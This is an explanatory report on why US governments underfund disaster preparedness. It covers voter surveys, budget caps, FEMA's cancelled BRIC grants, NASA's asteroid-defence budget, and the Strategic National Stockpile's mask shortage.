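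Respondents then rated imaginary governors seeking re-election. Some governors had raised taxes and cut other programmes to spend more on prevention or relief, and others had declined to. Raising prevention spending helped a governor 3.3 times as much as raising relief spending. The share of respondents who would "definitely" vote for the governor rose by 9.9 percentage points for prevention and 1.5 points for relief.

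Because people may say they support spending that they would not vote for, Gilens and colleagues also looked at real votes. They found 11 proposals on disaster prevention that state legislatures had put to voters between 1990 and 2022. Voters approved nine of them (82 per cent), compared with 75 per cent of all proposals that legislatures put to voters in a similar period. One more defeat would have put prevention below that average. Campaigners also timed some of the votes to follow a disaster. The evidence is enough to show that voters will pay for prevention when asked to on a ballot, but too thin to show that they prefer it to other proposals.

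The survey results are consistent with the county data, because the surveys told people exactly what a governor had done, whereas most voters in a presidential election do not know what Washington spent on levees in their county. A voter can want better levees and still choose a president on the economy or a war. The evidence that presidents gain no votes from preparedness therefore remains fairly strong, even though there is little evidence that Americans oppose it. Legislators may also misjudge the public. According to the 2035 Initiative's summary of their 2022 research, Anderson, DeLeo and Taylor found that voters wanted more money for both preparedness and relief, while legislators remained more willing to spend on relief.

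### Why officials hold back

An official who asks for preparedness money has little to show for it even when it works, because nobody can see the damage that a levee prevented. The spending also comes years before the full protection. After Hurricane Betsy hit New Orleans in 1965, the federal government began to improve the city's levees and planned to finish in 1978, long after the president who started the work would have had to leave office. Officials later moved the date to 1991 and then to 2008, and the work was still unfinished when Katrina hit in 2005.

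In *Preventing Prevention*, Gailmard and Patty (2019) argue that even fully rational voters can make the problem worse. In their model, politicians know their own motives but voters don't. Voters are certain that incumbents underspend on prevention, yet they re-elect them at very high rates and would punish an incumbent who spent more.

Suppose, as a simplified example, one governor in five is corrupt and always spends heavily on flood works to enrich friendly contractors. The other four are honest and spend heavily only when the danger is high, which happens one time in five. Out of every 100 governors, 20 would be corrupt heavy spenders and 16 would be honest heavy spenders. A voter who sees heavy spending and has no other information should conclude that the governor is probably corrupt, and vote for the opponent. Honest governors can predict this, so they underspend even when the danger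 is high. Voters know this, but still prefer low spenders because they are likely to be honest.

The evidence for this suspicion is mixed. Gilens and colleagues found that respondents did not consider the risk of misspent funds an especially good reason to prefer relief. But the study described hypothetical governors without mentioning contractors, cost overruns or opponents alleging waste, so respondents had little to be suspicious about. Healy and Malhotra found no clear sign that voters punish presidents for preparedness spending, though if the model is right, few presidents would have spent enough to be punished.

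Apart from any pressure from voters, budget rules can make preparedness harder to fund than relief. US law capped total annual appropriations from 1991 to 2002, from 2012 to 2021, and again in 2024 and 2025. Money that Congress and the president labelled as emergency spending did not count towards the cap. From 2012 the law also let Congress exceed the cap by a set amount for relief after declared disasters. A legislator who wanted another $100 million for flood defences usually had to take it from another programme under the cap, but often did not have to do so to get the same amount for flood victims. The binding caps have now lapsed, but the appropriations committees still divide a fixed total among their bills, and emergency money can still be excluded from that total.

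This rule may have affected the totals. Relief per person rose from $7.20 before the 1992 election to $37.42 before the 1996 election, just after the first caps took effect. But federal emergency officials told Healy and Malhotra that the government moved towards relief partly because critics had attacked its treatment of victims after a California earthquake in 1989 and Hurricane Andrew in 1992. The rule and this shift came at about the same time, so these figures cannot show how much each contributed.

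### The cycle of alarm and neglect

These pressures ease for a while after a major disaster. Newspapers cover the failed defences, opponents stop objecting to the cost, and a supplemental appropriation provides money outside the normal limits. Then other problems take over the news, the supplemental money runs out, and the programme relies on annual appropriations again until the next disaster. Stocks expire and trained staff leave. When US hospitals needed N95 masks in 2020, the national stockpile ran short.

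California's response to Hurricane Katrina is an example of the alarm phase. Experts had called the levees in the state's Central Valley a "ticking time bomb" well before the storm, but large-scale action came only afterwards. A year after Katrina, Californians approved $4.1 billion of borrowing for flood control with 64 per cent of the vote. The measure won 67 per cent in Los Angeles County, which stood to gain little from most of the work.

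Public concern can fade within two years. In late 2006, 30 per cent of New Orleans residents named repairs to levees, pumps and floodwalls as one of their top two priorities for rebuilding. By mid-2008, only 2 per cent of voters there named flood protection as their top concern. The earlier survey let people choose two priorities, but that alone is unlikely to explain such a large drop. The decline was milder after the covid-19 pandemic. When Gilens and colleagues repeated their survey in 2023, support for more prevention spending had fallen by 6.6 points in two years, though most people still ranked prevention above relief.

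Preparedness money can take years to shrink. A Stimson Center study group found that US domestic spending on counterterrorism peaked in 2008 at about 2.2 per cent of the federal budget, roughly five times its share in 2001, and was still 1.8 per cent in 2017. By then the programmes had large permanent agencies behind them, and voters saw airport security whenever they flew. Public health had neither advantage. The Blavatnik School of Government's *Costly mistakes*, an opinion article from early in the covid-19 pandemic, reported that federal funding for disease prevention had fallen by about $580 million since 2010. Congress then approved $8.3 billion to fight the new virus, more than a month after the World Health Organization had declared an emergency.

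Only some disasters start the cycle. Healy and Malhotra found that, across all counties, relief spending rose significantly with recent damage but preparedness spending did not. Ordinary floods and storms seem to bring relief money without a surge in preparedness spending, and only a disaster that dominates the national news sets off that surge. The evidence for the full cycle therefore comes from a few famous cases, which people may remember because the money surged and then fell.

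Some of the surge in spending after a disaster is good policy. Raising a school above flood level costs less during rebuilding than as a separate project, and a new disaster is evidence about how often such disasters happen. But the chance of a hurricane in New Orleans did not fall by anywhere near nine-tenths between 2006 and 2008.

### The cancelled BRIC grants

The largest recent cut in American preparedness followed a year of frequent disasters. GAO's *Disaster Assistance* (2025) reports 568 deaths in 2024 and 27 disasters that each did at least $1 billion of damage, up from 14 such disasters in 2018. On 4 April 2025 the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) announced the end of Building Resilient Infrastructure and Communities (BRIC), the country's largest competitive grant programme for work before disasters. FEMA called the programme wasteful and politicised in its press release.

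Congress had protected BRIC better than most preparedness programmes. A 2018 law let FEMA fund it from the Disaster Relief Fund by setting aside up to 6 per cent of the estimated cost of certain aid after each major disaster. The programme therefore did not need a separate vote each year, though its income would still fall after a run of mild years. The 2021 infrastructure law added $1 billion in advance, at $200 million a year from fiscal 2022 to 2026.

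Local governments asked for $15.7 billion in four rounds of FEMA grants, more than three times the $4.8 billion on offer, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FEMA's Building Resilient Infrastructure and Communities (BRIC)* (2026). But FEMA was slow to hand the money out, and by late March 2026 it had legally committed only $1 billion of the $4.6 billion it had selected for projects. Bureaucracy Times' *GAO Measured the Delay; A Judge Had Already Called It Illegal* (2026) reports GAO's finding that FEMA had closed out only 37 grants by March 2025. After five years, the programme's defenders had very few finished projects to cite.

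Twenty states sued in July 2025 over the ending of FEMA's BRIC program. FEMA's acting head told the court that the agency "has not ended the BRIC program, contrary to publicity otherwise". In August a judge barred the government from spending BRIC money on anything else. On 11 December the judge ruled that the administration had ended BRIC unlawfully and issued a permanent injunction. FEMA said it would comply but gave no timetable, so the states returned to court in February 2026. On 6 March the judge gave the agency 21 days to invite new applications.

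FEMA resumed BRIC under the court order on 25 March, with $1 billion for two years of grants, as Aoun Angueira (2026) reported in *FEMA complies with court order to resume major disaster preparedness grant program*. The injunction does not oblige FEMA to approve any particular project, and FEMA may replace BRIC with a different programme, according to the Congressional Research Service. The agency had about $5.1 billion available for BRIC in the spring of 2026, but had set aside nothing new since March 2025.

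FEMA awarded no BRIC grants between April 2025 and March 2026, and the ruling could not undo the damage. *When Federal Resilience Grants Disappear* (Brey, 2026) describes communities scrambling to scale back projects they had planned for years. Other funding has continued. *FEMA commits $1.3B to disaster recovery, resilience* (Lawrence, 2026) reports that in November 2026 FEMA was offering $400 million for flood reduction and had awarded nearly $900 million in recovery and mitigation grants, while shifting responsibility to local governments.

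FEMA made this cut when disasters were frequent and applicants plentiful, so fading memories and indifferent voters cannot explain it. The executive branch stopped a programme that Congress had already funded, and the states needed eight months and a lawsuit to establish that this was illegal. Applications for the new round closed on 23 July 2026. If FEMA takes its past median review time of seven to nine months, it will decide on them between February and April 2027, about two years after it cancelled the programme.

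## How did asteroid defence get its money?

Funding for protection against a hazard can grow during a long quiet period. The last object from space to flatten a large area exploded over an almost empty part of Siberia in 1908, and historians know of no city that an asteroid has destroyed. NASA, the US space agency, which pays for most of the world's asteroid searches, nevertheless raised its spending on asteroid defence from $3.7 million in fiscal 2009 to about $157 million in 2019. The expected annual loss had, if anything, fallen a little, because astronomers had found thousands more objects and none was on course to hit.

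### An order without money

In 1998 Congress gave NASA ten years to find 90 per cent of the near-Earth objects at least a kilometre wide. These are asteroids and comets whose orbits bring them close to Earth's, and one that size could cool the whole planet if it hit. NASA spent about $4 million a year on the search. It met the goal and has now found over 96 per cent. The search was cheap because large objects are bright enough to be seen with ordinary telescopes on the ground.

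Congress then set a much harder goal. The George E. Brown Jr. Near-Earth Object Survey Act of 2005 ordered NASA to find 90 per cent of the objects 140 metres or wider by 2020. An object of that size could devastate a region. It reflects about a fiftieth as much sunlight as an equally dark object a kilometre wide at the same distance, so astronomers need better instruments to see it.

The order was part of an authorisation act, and Congress specified no funding for the search. Casey Dreier, head of space policy at The Planetary Society, an advocacy group, reports in *How NASA's Planetary Defense Budget Grew By More Than 4000%* (2019) that NASA went on spending less than $4 million a year. This was about 0.02 per cent of its budget and less than its headquarters staff spent on travel. By January 2019 astronomers had found only 40 per cent of the objects, and NASA had no chance of meeting the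 deadline.

### The budget year by year

Dreier compiled the figures up to 2019. The later ones come from NASA's *FY 2026 President's Budget Request Summary*, which the White House sent to Congress in 2025. All are in millions of dollars.

| Fiscal year | Total | Main spacecraft project | Everything else, mostly telescope searches |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2009 | 3.7 | none | 3.7 |
| 2010 | 5.8 | none | 5.8 |
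| 2011 | 7.8 | none | 7.8 |
| 2012 | 20.4 | none | 20.4 |
| 2013 | 20.5 | none | 20.5 |
| 2014 | 40.5 | none | 40.5 |
| 2015 | 40.0 | none | 40.0 |
| 2016 | 50.0 | 6.4 (DART) | 43.6 |
| 2017 | 60.0 | 16.1 (DART) | 43.9 |
| 2018 | 76.0 | 41.0 (DART) | 35.0 |
| 2019 | 157.0 | 98.0 (DART) | 59.0 |
| 2024 | 296.7 | 255.7 (NEO Surveyor) | 41.0 |
| 2026, requested | 304.2 | 266.3 (NEO Surveyor) | 38.0 |
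| 2027, projected | 346.3 | 305.5 (NEO Surveyor) | 40.8 |
| 2028, projected | 81.0 | 37.1 (NEO Surveyor) | 44.0 |
| 2029, projected | 84.1 | 33.1 (NEO Surveyor) | 51.0 |
| 2030, projected | 74.0 | 33.0 (NEO Surveyor) | 41.0 |

DART, the Double Asteroid Redirection Test, was a spacecraft that NASA crashed into the small asteroid Dimorphos in 2022 to change its orbit. NEO Surveyor is a space telescope that will look for asteroids by detecting their heat.

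Nearly all the growth in asteroid defence spending since 2014 has come from two spacecraft, DART and NEO Surveyor. Total spending grew by more than 4,000 per cent in the ten years to 2019, but from a tiny base, and DART accounted for $98 million of the $157 million spent in 2019. Spending on everything else reached about $40 million in 2014 and was $41 million in 2024, although consumer prices had risen by about a third. It was higher in 2019, at $59 million, but that figure probably includes early design work on NEO Surveyor.

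### Why the money came

The budget doubled between 2013 and 2014. In February 2013, an object about 20 metres wide exploded over the Russian city of Chelyabinsk, injuring more than a thousand people, mostly with broken glass. Dreier points out that the White House had already finalised its 2014 request, including the increase, so the request was not the usual response to an alarm. The explosion might still have persuaded Congress to approve the increase, but that is hard to show, because NASA had also received everything it requested for this work in 2012 and 2013, and the budget did not rise again until 2016.

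The 2022 news report *Planetary Decadal Embraces Planetary Defense, Endorses NEO Surveyor* nevertheless credits Chelyabinsk with galvanising interest in the threat. The two accounts are compatible if interest and money respond to different things, as Dreier's later Planetary Society slides, *How Planetary Defense Grew More Than 4000% in 15 Years*, propose. Comets and near misses tended to bring new goals and studies, while budget increases came at other times. After fragments of a comet hit Jupiter in 1994, for example, members of the House called for a survey of kilometre-wide objects. NASA set up a Planetary Defense Coordination Office three years after Chelyabinsk, and a House committee chairman was still citing the explosion at a hearing in 2025, according to a Space Foundation summary.

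Dreier traces the increases to NASA's plans for astronauts. In 2009 a review panel called the programme to return to the Moon unsustainable and suggested visiting a near-Earth asteroid on the way to Mars. The White House cancelled the Moon programme in its 2011 budget request and asked for $20.8 million to find asteroids, up from $3.8 million the year before, partly because astronauts might visit one. NASA received $7.8 million that year and the full amount in 2012. The 2014 request doubled the sum, this time to help find a small asteroid that a robot could tow into orbit around the Moon.

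Dreier's evidence is the timing and NASA's own written justifications. In early 2010, a report from the National Research Council, which advises the government on science, had also argued for more money, so the first increase had at least two possible causes. Officials may also have mentioned astronauts because they thought it would help win funding. Still, Dreier works for a group that campaigns for asteroid defence and could have claimed credit for the increases, so his conclusion that NASA's internal needs mattered more is easier to believe. NASA dropped the towing mission in 2017, but the total budget kept growing because DART had begun.

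DART had local backing. Congress funded it in fiscal 2017 and 2018, before NASA formally proposed the mission. Dreier thinks this was probably because the Applied Physics Laboratory in Maryland would manage it and had no other planetary mission to follow the solar probe it was finishing. The benefit to Maryland was immediate and visible, which is rare for preparedness spending.

The 140-metre goal had brought in almost no money by itself, but it became useful once NASA had a project to attach to it. Committees could see how far the agency was from meeting the goal, and in 2019 the National Academies, the parent body of the National Research Council, concluded that an infrared space telescope was the most effective way to meet it in reasonable time. That report and the support of NASA's administrator got NEO Surveyor started. An earlier version had repeatedly lost competitions against purely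 scientific missions.

### NEO Surveyor, delayed and then protected

NASA gave planetary defence its own budget line in fiscal 2018, but kept it within the planetary science budget, which also funded missions to Mars and Jupiter. In March 2022, as part of the largest science request in its history, NASA proposed $39.9 million for NEO Surveyor in fiscal 2023, down from the $174.2 million it had planned a year earlier. The proposal would delay launch from 2026 to 2028. Amy Mainzer, who leads the survey, called the request "a complete shock" and said the project had no technical difficulties. NASA's deputy administrator said the agency had to set priorities.

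The House Appropriations Committee had directed NASA to spend at least $143.3 million on the telescope in fiscal 2022 and welcomed the 2026 launch date. That year's appropriations law took effect on 15 March 2022, and NASA proposed the delay 13 days later. A spending instruction in an annual appropriation binds an agency only for that year.

Funding soon recovered. In November 2022 NASA formally committed to build the telescope for about $1.2 billion and launch it by June 2028, instead of in 2026 as previously planned. NEO Surveyor received $255.7 million in fiscal 2024, more than three times the 2022 plan's figure for that year. Mainzer estimates that reaching the 140-metre goal will take about ten years from launch, but would take decades without the telescope.

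In 2025 the White House proposed cutting NASA's science budget by 47 per cent, yet it requested $266.3 million for the NEO Surveyor telescope, slightly more than in 2024. Congress rejected most of the cuts and gave NEO Surveyor $300 million for fiscal 2026 (Kiraly, 2026, *You just saved NASA's budget*). The funding law requires NASA to spend "no less than" the listed amounts, which makes it harder for the White House to withhold the money.

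Kiraly, who lobbies for The Planetary Society, credits a campaign that sent Congress nearly 85,000 messages. The campaign may well have helped save NASA's science budget, but it explains less about NEO Surveyor, which the White House had never tried to cancel. The telescope probably benefited from being close to launch and on budget. The White House's 2027 request would cut science by 46 per cent and end about 53 missions (Dreier, 2026, *The FY 2027 NASA budget request*). NEO Surveyor is among the few large missions near launch that the request would keep funding.

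The White House and the House Appropriations Committee have both proposed $283.7 million for the NEO Surveyor telescope in fiscal 2027, according to *House Appropriators advance key NASA funding bill* (Kiraly, 2026). NASA had projected $305.5 million, but Congress gave the project more than NASA requested the year before, so the two-year total would be about $584 million, against a plan of $572 million. The full House has not passed its bill, which includes $6 billion for NASA science. A Senate subcommittee proposed $7.43 billion for NASA science on 12 November 2026, according to *Senate Appropriations CJS Subcommittee Proposes $24.9 Billion for NASA in FY2027* (Smith, 2026). Until Congress agrees, NASA is running on the current stopgap. This does NEO Surveyor little harm, because it is already under construction and last year's rate is higher than this year's request. In October NASA (2026)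 announced progress on the spacecraft's largest component, its sunshade.

### What remains after the launch

NASA's 2026 request projects that planetary defence spending will fall from $346.3 million in 2027 to $81 million in 2028, a drop of 77 per cent, mostly because NASA will have finished paying for the telescope. The budget covers both a project, which has a total cost and an end date, and a standing capacity, meaning the staff, telescopes and computers that have to keep working every year for as long as the hazard exists.

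Running NEO Surveyor will cost about $33 million to $37 million a year, and the other work $41 million to $51 million. If those projections hold, NASA will spend about twice as much on standing capacity in 2028 as it did in 2024, even as its total asteroid budget falls sharply. Legislators who want to know whether the country is still prepared should look at spending on standing capacity rather than the total.

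The smaller budget, for finding and tracking asteroids from the ground, has weaker support. It pays for telescopes in Arizona, Hawaii and elsewhere, a radar in California, and the offices that collect sightings and calculate orbits. In the same request that protected NEO Surveyor, NASA proposed cutting this work from its 2024 level of $41 million to $38 million, citing "cost efficiencies". The Minor Planet Center depends on this budget to process the world's asteroid observations. It expects NEO Surveyor and a new observatory in Chile to send it ten times as much data as all current sources combined, and its director told Congress in 2025 that it would need better hardware, software and procedures. NASA could spend $1.2 billion on NEO Surveyor and then lack the much smaller sums needed to use its findings.

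The 2005 goal also depends on money for the 2030s. NASA expects NEO Surveyor to find at least two-thirds of the undiscovered 140-metre objects in its five-year survey, which would raise the share found from 45 per cent to about 82 per cent. Reaching 90 per cent would take until about 2038, but the mission is due to end in September 2033. Meeting the goal will require extending the mission or paying for more searching from the ground.

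NASA's projections to 2030 contain no new asteroid-defence spacecraft after NEO Surveyor. In 2019 Dreier expected a continuing series of missions to find and deflect asteroids. In 2022 a National Academies panel recommended that NASA practise sending a spacecraft quickly to a newly discovered object, but the projections don't include that mission either. Engineers who know how to hit an asteroid are part of the country's preparedness, and they will move to other work if nobody hires them for another mission.

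### The scare of 2024 YR4

In December 2024 a small telescope in Chile, funded from NASA's standing budget, found 2024 YR4, an asteroid 40 to 90 metres wide. The estimated chance that it would hit Earth in December 2032 rose above 1 per cent in January 2025 and reached 3.1 per cent on 18 February. A few days later, further observations ruled out an impact.

The 1 per cent trigger worked. When the estimate passed it, NASA notified other US agencies, an international network of astronomers and a group of space agencies that plans deflection missions. It was the first time NASA had used this formal procedure, according to The Space Review's *An asteroid's threatened impact may still impact planetary defense* (2025). But the trigger set off only these notifications. No law set aside money for a spacecraft if the chance had kept rising, so NASA would have had to ask Congress for it.

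Politicians responded warmly. Jared Isaacman, whom President Trump had nominated to run NASA, wrote that planetary defence seemed "disproportionately underfunded". At a House hearing in May 2025, one member asked whether NASA should spend more on it. The subcommittee's chairman cited a 2023 poll in which 60 per cent of Americans called planetary defence a top priority for NASA, compared with 12 per cent for sending people to the Moon.

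The asteroid defence budget barely changed after the 2024 YR4 scare. The request that spring trimmed the telescope searches. Congress later added $33.7 million for NEO Surveyor, but it was restoring money across NASA science at the time, so the scare may have had nothing to do with it. NEO Surveyor's official goal also wouldn't cover an asteroid like 2024 YR4, which was well below 140 metres.

NASA also did not find money for a new mission to Apophis, a larger asteroid that will pass closer to Earth than some satellites in April 2029 but has no risk of hitting it. The agency's science chief told the House hearing that NASA had looked for partners but could not proceed without "significant budget from us that we actually didn't have". NASA will instead redirect an existing spacecraft, which should arrive a couple of months after the flyby. The White House proposed cancelling that mission in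 its last two budget requests, but Congress kept it going in 2026 with about $20 million.

### Europe's version

The European Space Agency (ESA) pays for asteroid missions with money that ministers from its member countries pledge, about every three years, to the programmes they choose. In 2016 they did not pledge enough for a spacecraft that would have observed DART's collision at close range. They funded a replacement, Hera, in 2019. It reached Dimorphos in November 2026, four years after the crash. ESA's *Watch live* gives 25 November as the planned date for showing Hera's first close-up images.

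A pledge protects a European mission from yearly reversals like the one that hit NEO Surveyor in 2022, but a refusal can delay it by three years. That matters for Ramses, which ESA wants to send to Apophis before the 2029 flyby. ESA gave the mission some early money and left the decision on full funding to the ministers' meeting of November 2025. The flyby, unlike most events that preparedness budgets cover, has a known date, and the next regular meeting would come too late for it.

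## Why do pandemic stockpiles run down?

A medical stockpile needs money every year to stay the same size, because its contents expire. An anthrax vaccine lasts four years, and an antiviral pill against smallpox lasts seven. If a health ministry stops buying replacements, doctors will soon be unable to rely on its stock.

In March 2020 the contents of the US Strategic National Stockpile were worth about $7 billion, according to The Press Democrat's *Face masks in the national stockpile have not been substantially replenished*. From fiscal 2015 to 2021 the health department spent about $4.8 billion on products for it, apart from Covid-19 money, according to GAO's *HHS Should Address Strategic National Stockpile Requirements and Inventory Risks* (2022). At that rate, about $690 million a year, replacing the whole stock would have taken about ten years. Ventilators last longer than vaccines,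 and the Food and Drug Administration can extend some expiry dates after testing samples. But the same money also had to pay for products the stockpile had never held. Managers could not keep everything, and they did not replace the face masks in the decade before Covid-19.

### From $51 million to $1 billion a year

Congress first paid for the stockpile in fiscal 1999, with $51 million for drugs and vaccines against biological and chemical attacks. On 11 September 2001, staff got medical supplies to New York City within seven hours, according to ASPR's *Stockpile Responses*. After that day's attacks and the anthrax letters that followed, Congress raised the budget to $645 million. A 2002 law extended the stockpile's purpose to any public health emergency.

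The table shows regular funding for selected years in millions of dollars, excluding emergency supplementals. Figures up to 2023 come from *The Strategic National Stockpile* (Kuiken and Gottron, 2023), and later ones come from ASPR. A negative figure means that Congress took money back from Project BioShield that year or moved it elsewhere.

| Fiscal year | Stockpile | Project BioShield |
|---|---|---|
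| 1999 | 51 | none |
| 2002 | 645 | none |
| 2003 | 298 | none |
| 2005 | 467 | 2,503 |
| 2010 | 596 | −609 |
| 2013 | 478 | −415 |
| 2014 | 549 | 255 |
| 2016 | 569 | 510 |
| 2019 | 610 | 735 |
| 2023 | 965 | 820 |
| 2025 | 980 | 825 |
| 2026 | 1,000 | 850 |

The stockpile's budget fell by more than half the year after the 2002 peak, as the cycle of alarm and neglect would predict. It then recovered and stayed between $467 million and $610 million every year from 2005 to 2019. After adjusting for inflation, the 2019 budget was 12 per cent smaller than in 2010. In recent years, about a third of spending has gone on storage, transport and staff rather than products.

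### The missing masks

In 2006, when governments feared an influenza pandemic, the United States used supplemental money to stockpile 104 million N95 respirators, which are close-fitting masks that filter out at least 95 per cent of airborne particles. Federal planners regarded the purchase as only a start. *Personal Protective Equipment Supply Chain*, by Patel, D'Alessandro and colleagues, cites an estimate that health workers would need 1.7 billion to 3.5 billion N95s in a severe influenza pandemic.

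During the H1N1 influenza (swine flu) pandemic that began in 2009, the stockpile sent out about three-quarters of its N95 masks, roughly 85 million. Hospitals ordered so many masks that manufacturers built up a backlog of two to three years. In the summer of 2009, the manufacturers' trade association urged the government to restock immediately, and in 2010 an association of state health officials repeated the advice in a federally funded report.

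The Obama administration asked for $655 million for the stockpile for fiscal 2012, an increase of about 10 per cent. Republicans had just won the House and wanted to cut spending, and Congress approved $534 million. The next year the administration asked for only $486 million. The health secretary told Congress that the stockpile would prioritise replacing expiring smallpox vaccines and anthrax treatments. ProPublica, an investigative news organisation, later asked Denny Rehberg, who had chaired the responsible House subcommittee, about the cuts. He said nobody could have predicted the crisis: "You tell me what's going to happen in 2030".

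By December 2019 the stockpile held 12.6 million N95s, about an eighth of the 2006 purchase. Another 5 million had expired. Staff shipped nearly all the usable ones to the states over two weeks in March 2020.

Replacing the 85 million masks would have been cheap. At roughly a dollar each, the usual price before the pandemic, they would have cost $85 million, about a seventh of one year's budget. Masks from the 2009 pandemic began to expire about five years later, according to *As 2009 pandemic flu stockpiles expire, hospitals face 'sticker shock'* on HICprevent, a blog for hospital infection specialists. Spread over five years, the cost would have been about $17 million a year.

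But 85 million masks would have met only 2 to 5 per cent of the estimated need in a severe pandemic. Stocking even the lower estimate of 1.7 billion would have cost about $340 million a year in replacements, more than half the stockpile's budget, before warehouse costs. Kuiken and Gottron also conclude that demand in 2020 would probably have exceeded supply even if the government had refilled the stock. A full stock would still have protected hospital staff for some of the early weeks while factories expanded, and that protection was worth $17 million a year.

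### Selling stock before it expires

Governments can avoid some of the waste by rotating stock. Under a vendor-managed contract, the government pays a supplier to keep a set quantity in reserve, and the supplier sells the older items to its ordinary customers and replaces them with new ones. This works only if the product has enough other buyers, so it cannot work for anthrax vaccine, which has almost none. It would be easy for N95 masks, because American factories normally made about 1.5 billion a year and a reserve of 85 million is about three weeks' output.

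The health department ended all its vendor-managed contracts in 2017 because it judged them poor value or unhelpful for preparedness. Officials told GAO that rotation makes sense for an expensive drug with a short life, but that paying a vendor to rotate cheap, long-lasting items such as masks usually costs more than storing them. That may be true in accounting terms, but the comparison leaves out the chance that nobody will buy replacements when the stored masks expire, as happened after 2009. A rotation contract includes replacement in its regular fee.

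The stockpile also had no legal power to sell its own goods. Officials have asked Congress for that power and for permission to spend the proceeds on new stock in any later year.

### What the money bought instead

About three-quarters of the $4.8 billion went on vaccines and drugs against anthrax and smallpox, and about $6 million, or 0.1 per cent, on protective equipment such as masks and gowns.

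Managers of the US Strategic National Stockpile preferred products that nobody else would buy, since a hospital can order masks from a distributor but cannot order smallpox vaccine. The HHS Office of Inspector General's *The Strategic National Stockpile Was Not Positioned to Respond Effectively* (2023) explains that this policy failed because every country wants masks at once in a pandemic, and the United States depended on foreign factories whose governments could keep the output for their own people. A health department exercise in August 2019 had exposed this weakness, and the department's preparedness office, ASPR, sent out the findings in January 2020, the month of the first reported American cases of Covid-19.

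The Public Health Emergency Medical Countermeasures Enterprise (PHEMCE), a panel of experts from several agencies, was supposed to review the stockpile every year and recommend what to buy. In 2017 ASPR began to reorganise the panel, partly because officials thought it decided too slowly. Nobody was then responsible for completing the reviews, and ASPR skipped those for 2017, 2018 and 2019. It based its purchases for the next few years on the 2016 review and on instructions from the official in charge. The 2020 and 2021 reviews had little input from experts at other agencies.

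The missed reviews probably did not cause the mask shortage, because each review guides purchases about three years ahead. The 2017 review would have shaped spending in fiscal 2020, which began only three months before the pandemic. The 2016 review was completed on time and concentrated on influenza, nerve agents, radiation and biological weapons. The gap did, however, leave Congress without an up-to-date official account of what the stockpile lacked.

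GAO found that in July 2021 the stockpile held most of the product types that experts had recommended, but not enough of most of them. The officials responsible blamed the budget. An internal estimate put the need for fiscal 2022 at $1.8 billion, and Congress approved $845 million. But in most years since 2009 Congress had given the stockpile at least as much as the president requested. Much of the shortfall therefore arose before the request reached Congress, when the health department and the White House weighed the stockpile against their other programmes.

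ProPublica calculates that the stockpile would have received $321 million more by the end of the Obama administration if Congress had kept its funding at the 2010 level. That would have paid for the missing masks almost four times over, but given the managers' priorities, much of it would probably have gone to replacing expiring drugs.

### BioShield before and after 2013

Congress set aside $5.6 billion for Project BioShield's first ten years, but only about $3.3 billion remained after transfers to other programmes. Since fiscal 2014 Congress has funded the project one year at a time. It provided only $255 million and $225 million in the first two years, but about $6 billion in total over the ten years to 2023. After inflation, that was still about a third more than the original commitment provided after transfers.

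The earlier money had the advantage of being visible to firms beforehand, but it did not guarantee a finished drug. The first large contract, in 2004, promised VaxGen $877.5 million for a new anthrax vaccine. The government cancelled it two years later when VaxGen missed a clinical trial deadline. BioShield paid on delivery, so taxpayers lost little, but VaxGen never delivered the vaccine.

A guaranteed sale of the finished product had not been enough for a small company to get through years of costly testing. In December 2006, the month the contract collapsed, Congress created the Biomedical Advanced Research and Development Authority (BARDA) to pay for that testing. By May 2022 the FDA had cleared more than 60 products that BARDA had supported. By 2023 the health department had used BioShield to add 25 products to the stockpile, including vaccines against anthrax and smallpox and treatments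 for botulism, nerve agents, radiation and burns.

BioShield's long-term commitment covered buying new products but not keeping them in stock. BioShield usually pays for a product until the FDA approves it, and the stockpile's annual budget then normally takes over the cost of replacing it. Each approval therefore adds to the stockpile's yearly costs. For fiscal 2022, officials estimated that the stockpile needed $672 million, about 80 per cent of its appropriation, for products that BARDA had supported and was handing over. BioShield has had to buy some of these products itself because the stockpile could not afford them.

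### One customer and few suppliers

When a government is the only customer for a vaccine, the factory will close unless the government keeps buying. The 2016 review recommended giving priority to five products, four of them for anthrax and smallpox, to keep their production lines open. Between 2015 and 2021 the health department spent $1.7 billion on those four, all from a single manufacturer. That was more than a third of its spending on stockpile products, excluding Covid-19 money.

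This arrangement could distort the choice of threats. A company that depends on one contract has a strong reason to lobby for it, and nobody represents the manufacturer of a product that the stockpile has never bought. ASPR also keeps its recommendations stable so that firms can plan, and most were the same in 2021 as in 2015. The Alliance for Biosecurity (2025), an industry group, asked Congress for $1.588 billion for the stockpile in fiscal 2026, the same amount as the government's estimate of need.

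By law, however, the Department of Homeland Security decides which biological and chemical agents threaten the country, so suppliers did not pick anthrax and smallpox. Someone mailed anthrax in 2001, and the stockpile's smallpox vaccine proved useful in the 2022 outbreak of mpox, a related disease. To save money, the expert reviews also proposed holding less anthrax vaccine and, in 2015, fewer anthrax antibiotics, which a panel controlled by suppliers would have been unlikely to do.

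Earlier purchases probably explain more of the pattern than lobbying does. Letting millions of stockpiled doses expire looks like a loss of protection in a way that never buying masks does not. In December 2019 the department projected that anthrax and smallpox products alone would cost $1.04 billion in fiscal 2022, more than Congress appropriated for the entire stockpile that year. Outsiders cannot easily check whether the country needs so many doses, because the government keeps the recommended quantities secret.

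### The Covid-19 masks will expire too

Emergency money refilled the stockpile on a far larger scale than regular budgets ever had. By February 2022 the health department had committed about $10.5 billion of Covid-19 relief funds to it. The stockpile then held 626 million N95s, about fifty times as many as in December 2019, and 158,000 ventilators, up from 19,000. The government was already giving 400 million N95s to the public.

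The emergency laws did not provide money to store all this in later years. In 2022 the stockpile's managers expected to pay $111 million a year to store and service its ventilators, or 13 per cent of that year's regular budget. The goal for N95s was 300 million. If they last five years and cost a dollar each, replacing them would cost about $60 million a year. Masks the government bought in 2020 have probably begun to expire.

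States have the same problem. Many enlarged their own stockpiles during the pandemic and want federal help to maintain them, according to GAO's *HHS Should Address Strategic National Stockpile Coordination Challenges* (2024). At the time of the report, the federal government had not updated its main guide to using the national stockpile since 2014, so the guide still named the wrong agency as the stockpile's manager.

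### A lapsed law and a rising budget

The Pandemic and All-Hazards Preparedness Act of 2006, which Congress renewed in 2013 and 2019, sets out most of the US government's powers and duties in this field. Many of its provisions expired in September 2023. Congress extended several of them until 30 September 2025 but did not agree on a full renewal (Congressional Research Service, 2025). On 24 November 2026 a Democrat and a Republican introduced a new bill (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, *Trahan Dunn Introduce The Protecting Americans from All-Hazards Preparedness Act*, 2026). If it doesn't pass before the current Congress ends in early January, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

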